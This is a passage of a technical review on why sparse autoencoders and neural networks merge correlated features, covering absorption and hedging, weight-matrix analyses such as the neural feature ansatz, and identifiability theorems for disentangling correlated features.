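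Matryoshka autoencoders, an earlier fix for absorption, also have to reconstruct the input using only the first latents in their list, at several list lengths. This raises the loss if a general latent near the start is inactive when a more specific one is active. But each short list is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so hedging gets worse. Chanin and colleagues propose giving the shorter lists less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's incoming weights and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In a toy example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 made the latents almost perfect.

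On Gemma-2-2B, an intermediate weighting did better than both an ordinary autoencoder and a standard Matryoshka autoencoder on several measures, though one weight can't cancel both errors for every latent. One was targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a concept's latents damages a probe for that concept and leaves other probes intact. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later advised against this measure because its scores could get worse as an autoencoder was trained for longer. The improvements on feature splitting and on probes that use only a few latents don't depend on targeted probe perturbation.

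### Predictions and newer designs

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one shared latent becomes cheaper than several specific ones. Suppose an input contains $k$ related features, such as kinds of fruit, and each differs from their common direction by a residual of size $\alpha$. Using one shared latent instead of $k$ saves $k-1$ active latents but leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ for each feature. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active latent, sharing is cheaper when

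$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two features and falls towards $\alpha^2$ as $k$ grows, so larger groups are easier to merge. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings tested.

Training may not find a solution even if it has a lower loss. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on mixtures of 256 features in 64 dimensions. Some features formed nested pairs, in which one never appeared without the other. No autoencoder recovered all the features. None contained a latent that met the strict definition of a merged pair either, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair.

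The autoencoders reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but their latents matched the true features poorly. The median cosine between a feature and its closest latent was 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing, and doubling the number of latents helped more than any change in the penalty or the nesting. These results are evidence against the idea that nested features always produce neat pair latents. But between 23% and 48% of the latents were active on an average input, so the results may not apply to autoencoders that activate a few dozen latents out of many thousands.

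Several new designs try to reduce absorption in language models. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) adds a term that encourages latents to behave consistently across inputs. It had the lowest rates of absorption and feature splitting (where several latents share one feature) among designs with good reconstruction, a group that excludes Matryoshka autoencoders. *Tree SAE* (2026), which learns the feature hierarchy itself, also uses first letters to measure absorption. Good results on this task might apply only to spelling, so *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. It also measures partial absorption, which the original rate misses.

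Small differences between designs may not be reliable. When Chanin compared four versions of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The comparison didn't include the absorption measure.

Some autoencoders are also designed to make features share a latent. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that ordinary autoencoders split opposites such as "man" and "woman" into unrelated latents because activations can't be negative. Their design allows negative values, so a single latent can distinguish the two by its sign, positive for "man" and negative for "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues for a similar approach because it represents a pair of opposite features with one latent instead of two. The benefit depends on the features being opposites.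 When wheels and windows appear together, they would both push a shared latent in the same direction, or cancel out if it gave them opposite signs.

### A merging autoencoder or a merging network?

An autoencoder may merge two features into one latent even though the network under study keeps them separate. For example, the main latent for S did not activate on the word "short", but the linear probe of Chanin and colleagues could still detect "starts with S" in the language model's activity, and the model could give the word's first letter. In the colour-and-shape experiment, the small network kept colours and shapes on separate axes, but the autoencoders combined them.

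Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, show the same gap on a larger scale. They generated artificial activity in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, with hierarchies and correlations among them, and trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on it. They scored detectors by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most occurrences of a feature and gives few false alarms. The best design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, reached about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The features were therefore readable, but the autoencoders did not fully isolate them. Strengthening the correlations improved reconstruction but slightly reduced F1, as hedging predicts.

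However, poor recovery doesn't always involve co-occurrence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 features that occurred independently in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more frequent than others, three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most frequent ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Matryoshka had done best on the other artificial data but was among the three weaker designs here, so its advantage depends on the setting.

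A linear probe is the most direct control, provided that its examples include wheels without windows and windows without wheels. If the two always appear together, the probe can learn the pair as easily as the autoencoder did. If the probe succeeds on examples with only one of them, the network's activity distinguishes the features. To test whether the network uses that distinction, researchers also have to change the activity along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes, as the experiment on "short" did for one latent.

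Researchers can also change the autoencoder while keeping the network fixed. If a merged latent splits into wheels and windows when the autoencoder has more latents, the network already represented them separately. If the latent stays merged, the result is harder to interpret, because absorption gets worse with width. They could also retrain the autoencoder on a dataset with more examples that have one feature but not the other, such as bicycles, so that its training objective favors merging less.

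It would be evidence that the network itself merges features if linear probes could distinguish wheels from windows in an earlier layer but not in a later one, even when trained on many examples that contain only one of the two. A nonlinear classifier should also fail on the later layer, since a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

Latents that look interpretable also need to be compared with a control. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated test of latent interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In this test, one language model describes what activates a latent, and a second uses the description to predict when the latent will be active on new text.

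The restricted versions also performed similarly on probes that use only a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). A latent with a simple description is therefore weak evidence that the language model has a matching separate feature, unless the latent clearly outperforms one from a restricted autoencoder.

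## What do the weights show, and what can they not show?

Reading a network's weights directly avoids the risk that a sparse autoencoder will merge features the network keeps separate. The simplest test, used in the experiments on feature averaging, measures the cosine similarity between a unit's incoming weights and the patterns of known features. If the patterns for wheels and windows are perpendicular, a unit that combines them equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.

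Cosines leave out the bias. The two wheel-plus-window units from the street photographs, with biases of −¼ and −¾, have identical cosines, but only the first responds to a wheel alone. Cosines are also harder to interpret when features overlap. Suppose the wheel and window patterns have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with each other. A unit whose weights match the wheel pattern exactly responds to a window 60% as strongly as to a wheel. A unit that responds to wheels but ignores windows needs weights with some of the window pattern subtracted, so its cosine with the wheel pattern is only 0.8, even though it is the more selective wheel detector.

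The comparison also requires knowing the features' patterns beforehand. In the first layer, these can be patterns of pixels. A deeper layer receives the activity of earlier units, so researchers first have to estimate which direction in that activity represents wheels.

### Which inputs share units

To summarise a whole layer, let $W$ be its weight matrix, with one row per unit and one column per input. The entry of $W^TW$ for inputs $i$ and $j$ is

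$$(W^TW)_{ij} = \sum_u W_{ui}\,W_{uj},$$

where the sum covers all units $u$. A diagonal entry is the total squared weight on one input. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the units mostly give two inputs weights of the same sign, and negative if the signs mostly differ. The table applies this to four small layers, whose two inputs are the strengths of wheels and windows.

| Weights of the two units | Diagonal entries of $W^TW$ | Off-diagonal entry | Can a weighted sum recover each feature before the ReLU? |
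|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | No |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The layer with two identical units has merged the features, and $W^TW$ correctly shows this. The layer with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) has an off-diagonal entry almost as large as its diagonal ones, but the next layer can still recover both features. A large off-diagonal entry therefore shows that units use two inputs jointly, but not that the layer has lost the distinction between them.

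The opposite error occurs when the two units have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units mix wheels with windows, but their contributions to the off-diagonal entry are 1 and −1, which cancel, so $W^TW$ is 2 times the identity matrix, the same pattern as for separate detectors. The companion matrix $WW^T$, which compares units instead of inputs, is also 2 times the identity, so it doesn't reveal the mixing either. In general, rotating the layer leaves $W^TW$ unchanged, just as it left the reconstructions of a linear autoencoder unchanged.

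With ReLU units, the mixed layer loses information about the wheels, yet its $W^TW$ looks like that of a layer with perfect separation. The two mixed units output 1 and 0 when wheels have strength 0.2 and windows have strength 0.8, and they give the same outputs for windows alone at strength 1. Separate detectors would output 0.2 and 0.8 for the first input and 0 and 1 for the second.

### The neural feature ansatz

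Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a link between $W^TW$ and the inputs that affect a network's answer. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form that has to prove itself by its results) holds that, in every layer of a trained network,

$$W^TW \;\propto\; \frac1n\sum_{p=1}^n \nabla f(x_p)\,\nabla f(x_p)^T .$$

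Here $x_p$ is the layer's input for training example $p$, and the gradient $\nabla f(x_p)$ gives how much the network's output changes when each coordinate of $x_p$ changes slightly. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each coordinate affects the output, and its off-diagonal entries measure whether two coordinates tend to affect the output on the same examples and in the same direction.

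The ansatz fits many trained networks well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as recognising a smile, it was at least 0.97 in the first layer.

They also used the matrices to find out what a network relied on. One network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but the diagonals of both matrices were largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. This is good evidence about which pixels the network used, but it is little evidence about merging, because the diagonal doesn't show whether the same units combined eyes and lips.

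The off-diagonal entries of the gradient matrix have a different weakness: they depend on which features occur together in the data, even if the network detects each one separately. An example from Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, makes this clear. The network has one ReLU unit for each of two inputs and adds their outputs, so $W^TW$ is the identity. If each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, both units are active on a quarter of the examples. The average gradient outer product is then

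$$\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails, even though the network computes its target perfectly. If the two inputs always have the same sign, every entry of the gradient matrix becomes ½. A network with a single merged unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, would have the same gradient matrix on these data, but the two networks would still have different weights.

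Tansley and colleagues also restore the ansatz in their example by adding a third unit with weights (1, 1) and a readout weight of zero. The diagonal entries of $W^TW$ are then 2 and the off-diagonal entries are 1, which makes the matrix proportional to the gradient matrix. But the new unit has no effect on the answer, so anyone who uses $W^TW$ to explain how a network reaches its answers also needs to check the readout.

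Tansley and colleagues prove that a version of the ansatz, with a different exponent, holds for linear networks. In a network with $L$ layers, the first layer's $W^TW$ equals the gradient matrix raised to the power $1/L$ if adjacent layers start with suitably balanced weights. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the relation eventually holds from other starting points too.

### A condition that holds at convergence

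Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the ansatz with a formula that they can prove. They assume that training includes weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and has converged, so that the gradient of the penalised error with respect to $W$ is zero. Multiplying that equation by $W^T$ and applying the chain rule gives

$$W^TW = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n (\nabla_h \ell_i)\,h_i^T ,$$

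where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$, and $\nabla_h\ell_i$ is the gradient of that example's error with respect to the layer's input. The entry for wheels and windows is positive if, across the examples with windows, a stronger wheel signal would on balance still reduce the error.

In the earlier regression with a weight penalty, for example, the weights settled at 0.7 on A and 0.2 on B, so the off-diagonal entry of $W^TW$ is 0.14, although the target depends only on A. The remaining error, $0.3A - 0.2B$, has a covariance of 0.04 with B, which pushes B's weight up exactly as hard as the penalty pushes it down. In this case the theorem both describes the merger and explains why it lasts.

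Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the formula on networks with five hidden layers that had learned to classify handwritten digits or small photographs. At convergence, the formula generally matched $W^TW$ more closely than the ansatz did. But it matched poorly during most of the training on photographs, so it is of little use for following a merger as it forms or breaks up.

They also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails badly. A network with ten hidden units, which square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, had to learn

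$$y = 0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 .$$

All but about one in 100,000 training inputs were (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, small changes to $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone don't affect the answer, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ dominate the average gradient outer product. The network still learned the second product from the rare inputs, and because that product's coefficient is fifty times the first's, most of the weight went to $x_3$ and $x_4$. The cosine between the gradient matrix and $W^TW$ was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the new formula.

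The dataset is deliberately extreme, but it is relevant to the rare bicycles among the street photographs. Averaging gradients over ordinary photographs could hide something the network learned from these exceptions, even though its weights contain it. The theorem doesn't solve the problem of the mixed units, because it is a formula for $W^TW$, which can't distinguish (1, 1) and (1, −1) from separate detectors.

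### Sign patterns in Boolean networks

Examining the signs in each row of $W$ is one way to keep the information that $W^TW$ loses. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) did this in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* for networks that had learned Boolean formulas, such as "($x_3$ and $x_{11}$) or ($x_9$ and $x_{13}$)". Each bracketed group is a clause, and the formula is true if at least one clause is true. In their theory, called feature channel coding, a clause's code is the set of hidden units that combine its variables. Each of these units gives all the clause's variables positive weights and passes the result to the readout with a positive weight.

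In a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and eight two-variable clauses, six hidden units formed the code for "$x_3$ and $x_{11}$". Each had a negative bias, so two active variables excited it much more than one did. The codes overlapped, and one unit belonged to four of them. The readout could still identify a true clause because a true clause activated all the units in its code, whereas two variables from different clauses had fewer units in common.

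The network had twice as many hidden units as clauses, so a shortage of units can't explain the overlap. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are far more of them than codes that use one unit per clause. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Units with negative readout weights tended instead to give the two variables in a clause weights of opposite sign, so they responded when only one was present, and their response counted against the answer "true". The network therefore contained units like both (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose contributions partly cancel in $W^TW$. Adler and colleagues avoided the cancellation by taking the absolute value of every first-layer weight and then finding, for each input, the other input with the most similar column. This recovered almost the whole formula whenever the network had enough training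 data to generalise well.

For a more systematic count, they trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units on clauses of four variables. For each clause, they counted the units with positive readout weights that had positive weights on all four variables. They repeated the count with random weights, keeping the number of units with positive readout weights and the overall share of positive weights the same. With 64 hidden units and four clauses, the trained networks had an average of 14 matching units per clause. Chance would give about two if positive and negative signs were equally likely.

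The excess shrank as the number of clauses grew. About half the hidden units had positive readout weights, and about half of the weights on those units were positive. With 32 hidden units, that makes about 256 positive weights, enough for 64 complete groups of four, or two per clause for 32 clauses. The trained networks reached this limit, and their errors began to rise when the average number of groups per clause fell below about 1.5 to 2. In an experiment with 64 clauses and 128 hidden units, the pattern was still almost 1.7 times as common as in random weights.

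This is strong evidence that training groups the variables of a clause, but the grouping has two possible causes. The task requires it, since a clause is true only if all four of its variables are. The variables also occurred together in the training data, where every example contained three or all four variables of some clause. A control experiment could keep the formula and change which variables occur together. If the codes still followed the clauses, the task would be the better explanation.

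### Units for single features

Neural networks sometimes develop units that respond to only one category. Psychologists who modelled the mind with such networks long assumed that every feature was spread over many units, and few of them examined single units to check. In small feed-forward networks trained on generated data, the number of selective units rises and then falls as the hidden layer gets wider. The width at which it peaks depends on the size and sparsity of the inputs and the number of examples. Giving each class its own output sharply reduces the number of selective units, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, increases it.

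None of these settings changes what the features are. A network may therefore have few selective units because it was trained with little dropout, or with one output per class, and still hold all its features in recoverable mixtures.

One can also measure how few units are enough to read out a feature, rather than look for units that respond only to that feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, did this with Colored-MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits in which colour is spuriously correlated with the label. Digits 0 to 4 had one label and digits 5 to 9 the other. The digit was red in 90% of the images with the first label and green in 90% of those with the second.

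Li, Gai and Zhang trained a network to predict the label, then froze everything except the readout. They retrained the readout once to identify the digit group and once to identify the colour, each time with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to zero. The digit-group readout used only three of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, and the colour readout used only one, which was not among those three. They conclude that different neurons model the two features, as their theory of training assumes.

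The result suggests that the layer had not merged digit and colour into one direction, despite their correlation. It doesn't show that each of the four units detects only one feature. Let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for green, and let $d$ be +1 or −1 for the two digit groups. A unit that outputs $2c + d$ mixes both features, but its sign always gives the colour, so a sparse colour readout could use that unit alone. The other 28 units might also carry information about either feature. The penalty favours readouts that leave out redundant units, so a unit with a weight of zero can still be informative.

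A unit that detects only colour predicts the digit group correctly for 90% of the images, so the digit readout also needs testing on the other 10%. Because the new readouts use only the last hidden layer, they can't show whether earlier layers also have separate groups of neurons, as the theory assumes.

### Equal roles, unequal shares

Two features may account for very different amounts of a network's activity even if the network represents them separately. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute two independent features of 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new examples, so the features had equal roles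 in the output.

In the last hidden layer, however, the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in activity than the hard one did. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Features present in 10% of the examples also tended to account for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of this difference comes from how variance is calculated. If two features shift the activity by the same distance, the rarer one accounts for only 36% as much variance, because $0.1\times0.9$ is 36% of $0.5\times0.5$.

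The unequal shares were not a sign of merging, because Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about one feature for every example, without changing its answers about the other, by shifting the activity along the first feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. A larger readout weight can compensate for a weak signal. For example, activity of 10 with a readout weight of 0.1 contributes as much as activity of 1 with a weight of 1.

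Methods that keep only the strongest patterns can therefore miss a feature that the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced one network's activity to its first two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance and didn't recover until they kept at least four components.

The bias doesn't always favour easy features. In one set of image experiments, both ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets learned colour more easily than shape, but colour had the largest share in the ordinary networks and shape had the largest share in the ResNets. The size of a feature's share is therefore a poor guide to its importance unless we also know how the architecture and training affect it.

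A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), defends the analysis of representations within these limits, because the easy features that stand out do affect the network's behaviour. The features that don't stand out are harder to find unless researchers already know what to look for. To measure how strongly a network represented the hard feature in all its possible forms, the researchers had to list every relevant pattern of inputs. They could do that for four binary inputs, but nobody can do it for the features of natural photographs.

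## When do the data allow features to be separated?

No training method can separate two features that always occur together. Suppose every photograph in a collection contains either both wheels and windows or neither. Let $p$ be the pattern of pixels that wheels produce and $q$ the pattern that windows produce, so that a photograph of both is $p + q$. The collection then contains only the sum. Someone who knew nothing about cars could divide the sum into wheels and windows, divide it into a left half and a right half, or leave it whole, and each description would fit every photograph equally well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the same point about features in language models in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

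### How many combinations are enough?

The table shows what a learner could work out from other collections if photographs are noise-free sums of two patterns, neither pattern has negative values, and wheels and windows occupy different pixels.

| Missing from the data | Photographs that remain | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0,\ p,\ q,\ p+q$ | Both patterns |
| Neither part | $p,\ q,\ p+q$ | Both patterns |
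| Both parts together | $0,\ p,\ q$ | Both patterns, but not whether they can occur together |
| Windows alone | $0,\ p,\ p+q$ | The wheels; the other pattern could be anything from the windows to the whole car |
| Wheels alone and windows alone | $0,\ p+q$ | Only the sum |
| Neither part and windows alone | $p,\ p+q$ | As with windows alone missing, but the wheels could also be background |

If windows never appear without wheels but every other combination occurs, two descriptions fit the data equally well. One uses the features "wheels" and "windows", and the other uses "wheels alone" and "whole car". Absorption in sparse autoencoders arises in this situation because the sparsity penalty favours the second description.

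Without noise, one photograph of each part alone is enough, as in the earlier argument about non-negative factorisation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) similarly puts the theoretical minimum at a couple of examples in which two concepts don't vary together. Noise raises the number of examples needed. If a combination occurs in 1% of cases, a collection of 10,000 examples will contain about 100 of it, and averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the noise to a tenth of what it is in one. If the combination occurs in one case in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the collection doesn't contain it, and a single example could easily be an error.

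Suppose 1% of the photographs show wheels without windows, 1% show windows without wheels, and the rest are divided equally between cars and empty streets. The correlation between wheels and windows is then 0.96. The 200 photographs that show only one of the two contain enough information to separate the features, but gradient descent in the earlier regression would learn their difference 49 times as slowly as their sum.

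### Parts in every combination

For more than two features, Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* gives conditions under which non-negative factorisation finds the true features. It considers images of an object with several moving parts and treats each part in each position as a separate feature. Every image must be a non-negative sum of these features, each feature must have a pixel of its own that shows whether it is present, and the set of images must include every combination of the parts' positions.

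One set of test images shows a stick figure with four limbs, each of which can take four positions. There are 256 images and 16 features, one for each position of each limb. A published factorisation program recovered all 16, but several of them also contained faint copies of the figure's torso, which is the same in every image. Each limb is always in one of its four positions, so adding the torso to all four versions of a limb still reproduces every image.

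Requiring every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten such limbs would need more than a million images. The proof uses this requirement to ensure that, for each feature, there are enough varied images that lack it. The absence must also be visible, because if every pixel is at least slightly bright in every image, many different sets of parts fit the images.

In very small collections, features may not be separable even when every combination appears. Two limbs with two positions each give four features and only four images, so a factorisation can use the four whole images as its parts and reproduce the data exactly. The uniqueness claim as stated seems to overlook this case. The sparse autoencoder experiment with two colours and two shapes also had as many combinations as features, which favoured learning colour-shape pairs.

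### The impossibility theorem

If features can determine an image in any way, not just by adding patterns, then even seeing all four combinations of wheels and windows is not enough to separate the two features. Suppose wheels and windows are each present in half the photographs, independently. Define a feature, "odd", that is present when a photograph contains exactly one of the two. Anyone who knows whether a photograph has wheels and whether it is odd can work out whether it has windows. "Wheels" and "odd" are also independent, and each is present half the time. An autoencoder with a flexible enough decoder could therefore use "wheels" and "odd" instead of "wheels" and "windows" and generate exactly the same photographs with the same frequencies.

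Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general version for continuous features. In a disentangled representation, a change in one underlying feature changes only one coordinate of the representation. For any set of two or more independent features $z$ with a probability density, they construct alternative features

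$$z' = s^{-1}\big(A\,s(z)\big).$$

The function $s$ stretches each feature separately to give it a standard Gaussian distribution. The matrix $A$ then rotates the result, and $s^{-1}$ reverses the stretching. Independent Gaussians with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so $z'$ has the same distribution as $z$. But with a suitable rotation, every new feature depends on all the old ones.

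A model based on $z'$ can produce the same images as one based on $z$, so a method that receives only the images can't identify the true features. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this remains true even with infinite data.

The theorem rules out any guarantee of finding the true features in arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that helps some networks find them. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which add noise to the hidden representation and penalise it for differing from a fixed distribution, usually one with independent coordinates. The researchers compared six training objectives, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds,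 on seven image collections with known features.

On average, the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Some networks separated the features well, but no measure that works without labels, including reconstruction error, reliably identified them. Settings chosen for their high score on one dataset matched or beat random settings on a randomly chosen dataset in only 59.3% of trials. Locatello and colleagues therefore doubt that networks can reliably learn to separate features without some form of supervision.

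### Training on correlated features

Most datasets in this field have independent features, as the training objectives assume. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. Their opening example is foot length and body height, which a network might encode as a single feature, size. They trained 4,260 models on data in which selected pairs of features were correlated and the others were independent.

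In one dataset of computer-generated scenes, an object's size was correlated with the viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, the models typically used two hidden units for the pair. One varied along the line on which size and angle increased together, and the other varied across that line, much like the sum and difference in the earlier regression. A score for how hard two features were to separate averaged 0.38 for size and angle when they were strongly correlated, compared with a median of 0.09 for uncorrelated pairs. The score for size and angle was 0.13 when their correlation was weak and 0.08 when they were uncorrelated.

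The training objective partly explains this result. Suppose wheels and windows are each present in half the photographs and nearly always occur together. A model with an independent unit for each would generate wheels alone a quarter of the time, which doesn't match the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model that assumes independent features can perfectly match data whose true features are correlated only if its representation is entangled. The proof assumes that a smooth, reversible transformation can turn the correlated features into independent ones.

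They then used a few labels to repair the representation. They trained a linear regression to predict size and angle from the two mixed units, and replaced those units with its predictions.

| Correlation | Score without labels | Score with 100 labels | Score with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Second strongest | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A linear regression can only recombine what the two units already contain, so the hidden layer had preserved much of the distinction between size and angle. The labels were mainly needed to identify which combination of units corresponded to which feature. The regression sometimes failed to separate features when more than two units were mixed, or when a feature, such as colour, had no natural order.

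Instead of labels, the networks could be given pairs of images that differed in exactly one feature, without being told which one. They often reached a perfect disentanglement score, even when the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data. Single images show only which values occur together, but these pairs also show one feature changing while the other stays fixed.

### When every combination is possible

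Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, still use unsupervised training but replace the assumption of independence with the weaker assumption that every combination of feature values is possible, however rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible.

If two features each range from 0 to 1 and every combination is possible, the data fill a square, though a correlation leaves parts of it sparsely filled. The sum and difference of the features fill a diamond instead, because the sum can reach 2 only when both features are 1 and their difference is 0. The shape can therefore show that features have been mixed in this way, even when they are correlated.

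To use this in training, Roth and colleagues take two hidden units and list every combination of the values they had in a batch of images. They find the combination farthest from any actual image in the batch and penalise that distance. They check only pairs because there are too many larger combinations. Ten features with four values each have more than a million combinations of all ten values, but only 720 combinations of two values.

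The table gives median disentanglement scores, out of 100, for the same kind of computer-generated scenes. The tests used uncorrelated images.

| Correlations during training | Standard variational autoencoder | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair of features | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One feature correlated with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

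The penalty helped in every case, but scores still fell substantially as more features became correlated. On a dataset of simple shapes, correlating one pair of features reduced the standard score from 32.2 to 9.5, and the penalty raised it only to 19.7. These results also use tuned settings, which are hard to choose without labels.

A square region doesn't prove that a representation has the right features, either. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) derived the same condition from a theory of causality and originally claimed that it was enough to identify the features. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample that rotates a disc in the middle of the square, by an angle that falls smoothly to zero at the disc's edge, and leaves the rest of the square unchanged. The data still fill the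 same square, but inside the disc each new coordinate mixes the two features.

A guarantee therefore also needs a restriction on how features produce images, the simplest being that the relation is linear. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves that, under a restriction of this kind, correlated features can be identified if every pair of values is possible and the features have bounded ranges. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) also restricts the mapping from features to images and assumes that every combination of values has nonzero probability.

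### Information from changes

Recent theorems show when changes in the data allow features to be separated. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) considers several environments in which the hidden features have different distributions but produce the observations in the same way. One environment could be a winter collection in which snow covers many car windows. If the distributions differ in enough ways, the data determine the hidden features and the causal links between them, even if no environment changes only one feature.

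*Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that, under its model, the number of environments needs to grow only as the logarithm of the number of features. Each environment can change several features, and the learner doesn't have to know which ones. Logarithmic growth is plausible because each feature is either changed or unchanged in each environment. Ten environments therefore allow 1,024 patterns, so a thousand features could each have a different one.

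*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) separates concepts using the difference between a language model's representations of two texts. The concepts can be correlated, and as many as all but one can change in each pair of texts, but separation isn't guaranteed if two concepts always change together. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) compares classes. For example, cars have both wheels and windows, while houses have windows but no wheels, so comparing cars with houses could help separate wheels from windows.

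The way features affect an image can also help separate them. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, identify groups of features by their separate effects on the observations, even if the features are statistically dependent. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) combines this kind of evidence with changes between distributions. Both approaches still need the features to vary separately sometimes, because two features that always have the same value amount to one variable.

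Theorems about sparse autoencoders also exclude the hardest cases. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes that features rarely occur together. Peng and colleagues assume that each input contains at most $K$ features and that the data include a rich variety of inputs for every set of $K$ features. They prove that any smaller set of features that fits the data exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ features for one input.

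The paper's example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, the person also needs the word "nosidewalk", so the new vocabulary is no smaller and the description is longer. However, the theorem limits the length of the longest description, not the average length. The invented words give shorter descriptions on average if more than half the scenes contain both a tree and a sidewalk, so a penalty on average activity can still favour merging the two features.

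Peng and colleagues extend their theory to hierarchies and predict that large enough autoencoders will recover both general and specific features. On three hierarchies in two text-embedding models, autoencoders with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered features best at every level. But Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider autoencoders. The two studies used different models and measures, and Peng and colleagues' prediction depends on choosing the right sparsity.

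### Missing information or a failure of training?

If another training method separates the features using the same data, the data contained enough information to do so, and the first method failed to use it. For example, the error-driven rule separated the correlated bars where the Hebbian rule didn't, but neither rule could separate them reliably once the partners always appeared together.

By the same test, averaging features that share a label is a failure of training, because Min and Vidal's polynomial ReLU learned a robust classifier from such data without finer labels. In Jarvis and colleagues' data, by contrast, an object's features and its index always occurred together, so a preference for the features had to come from the network's design.

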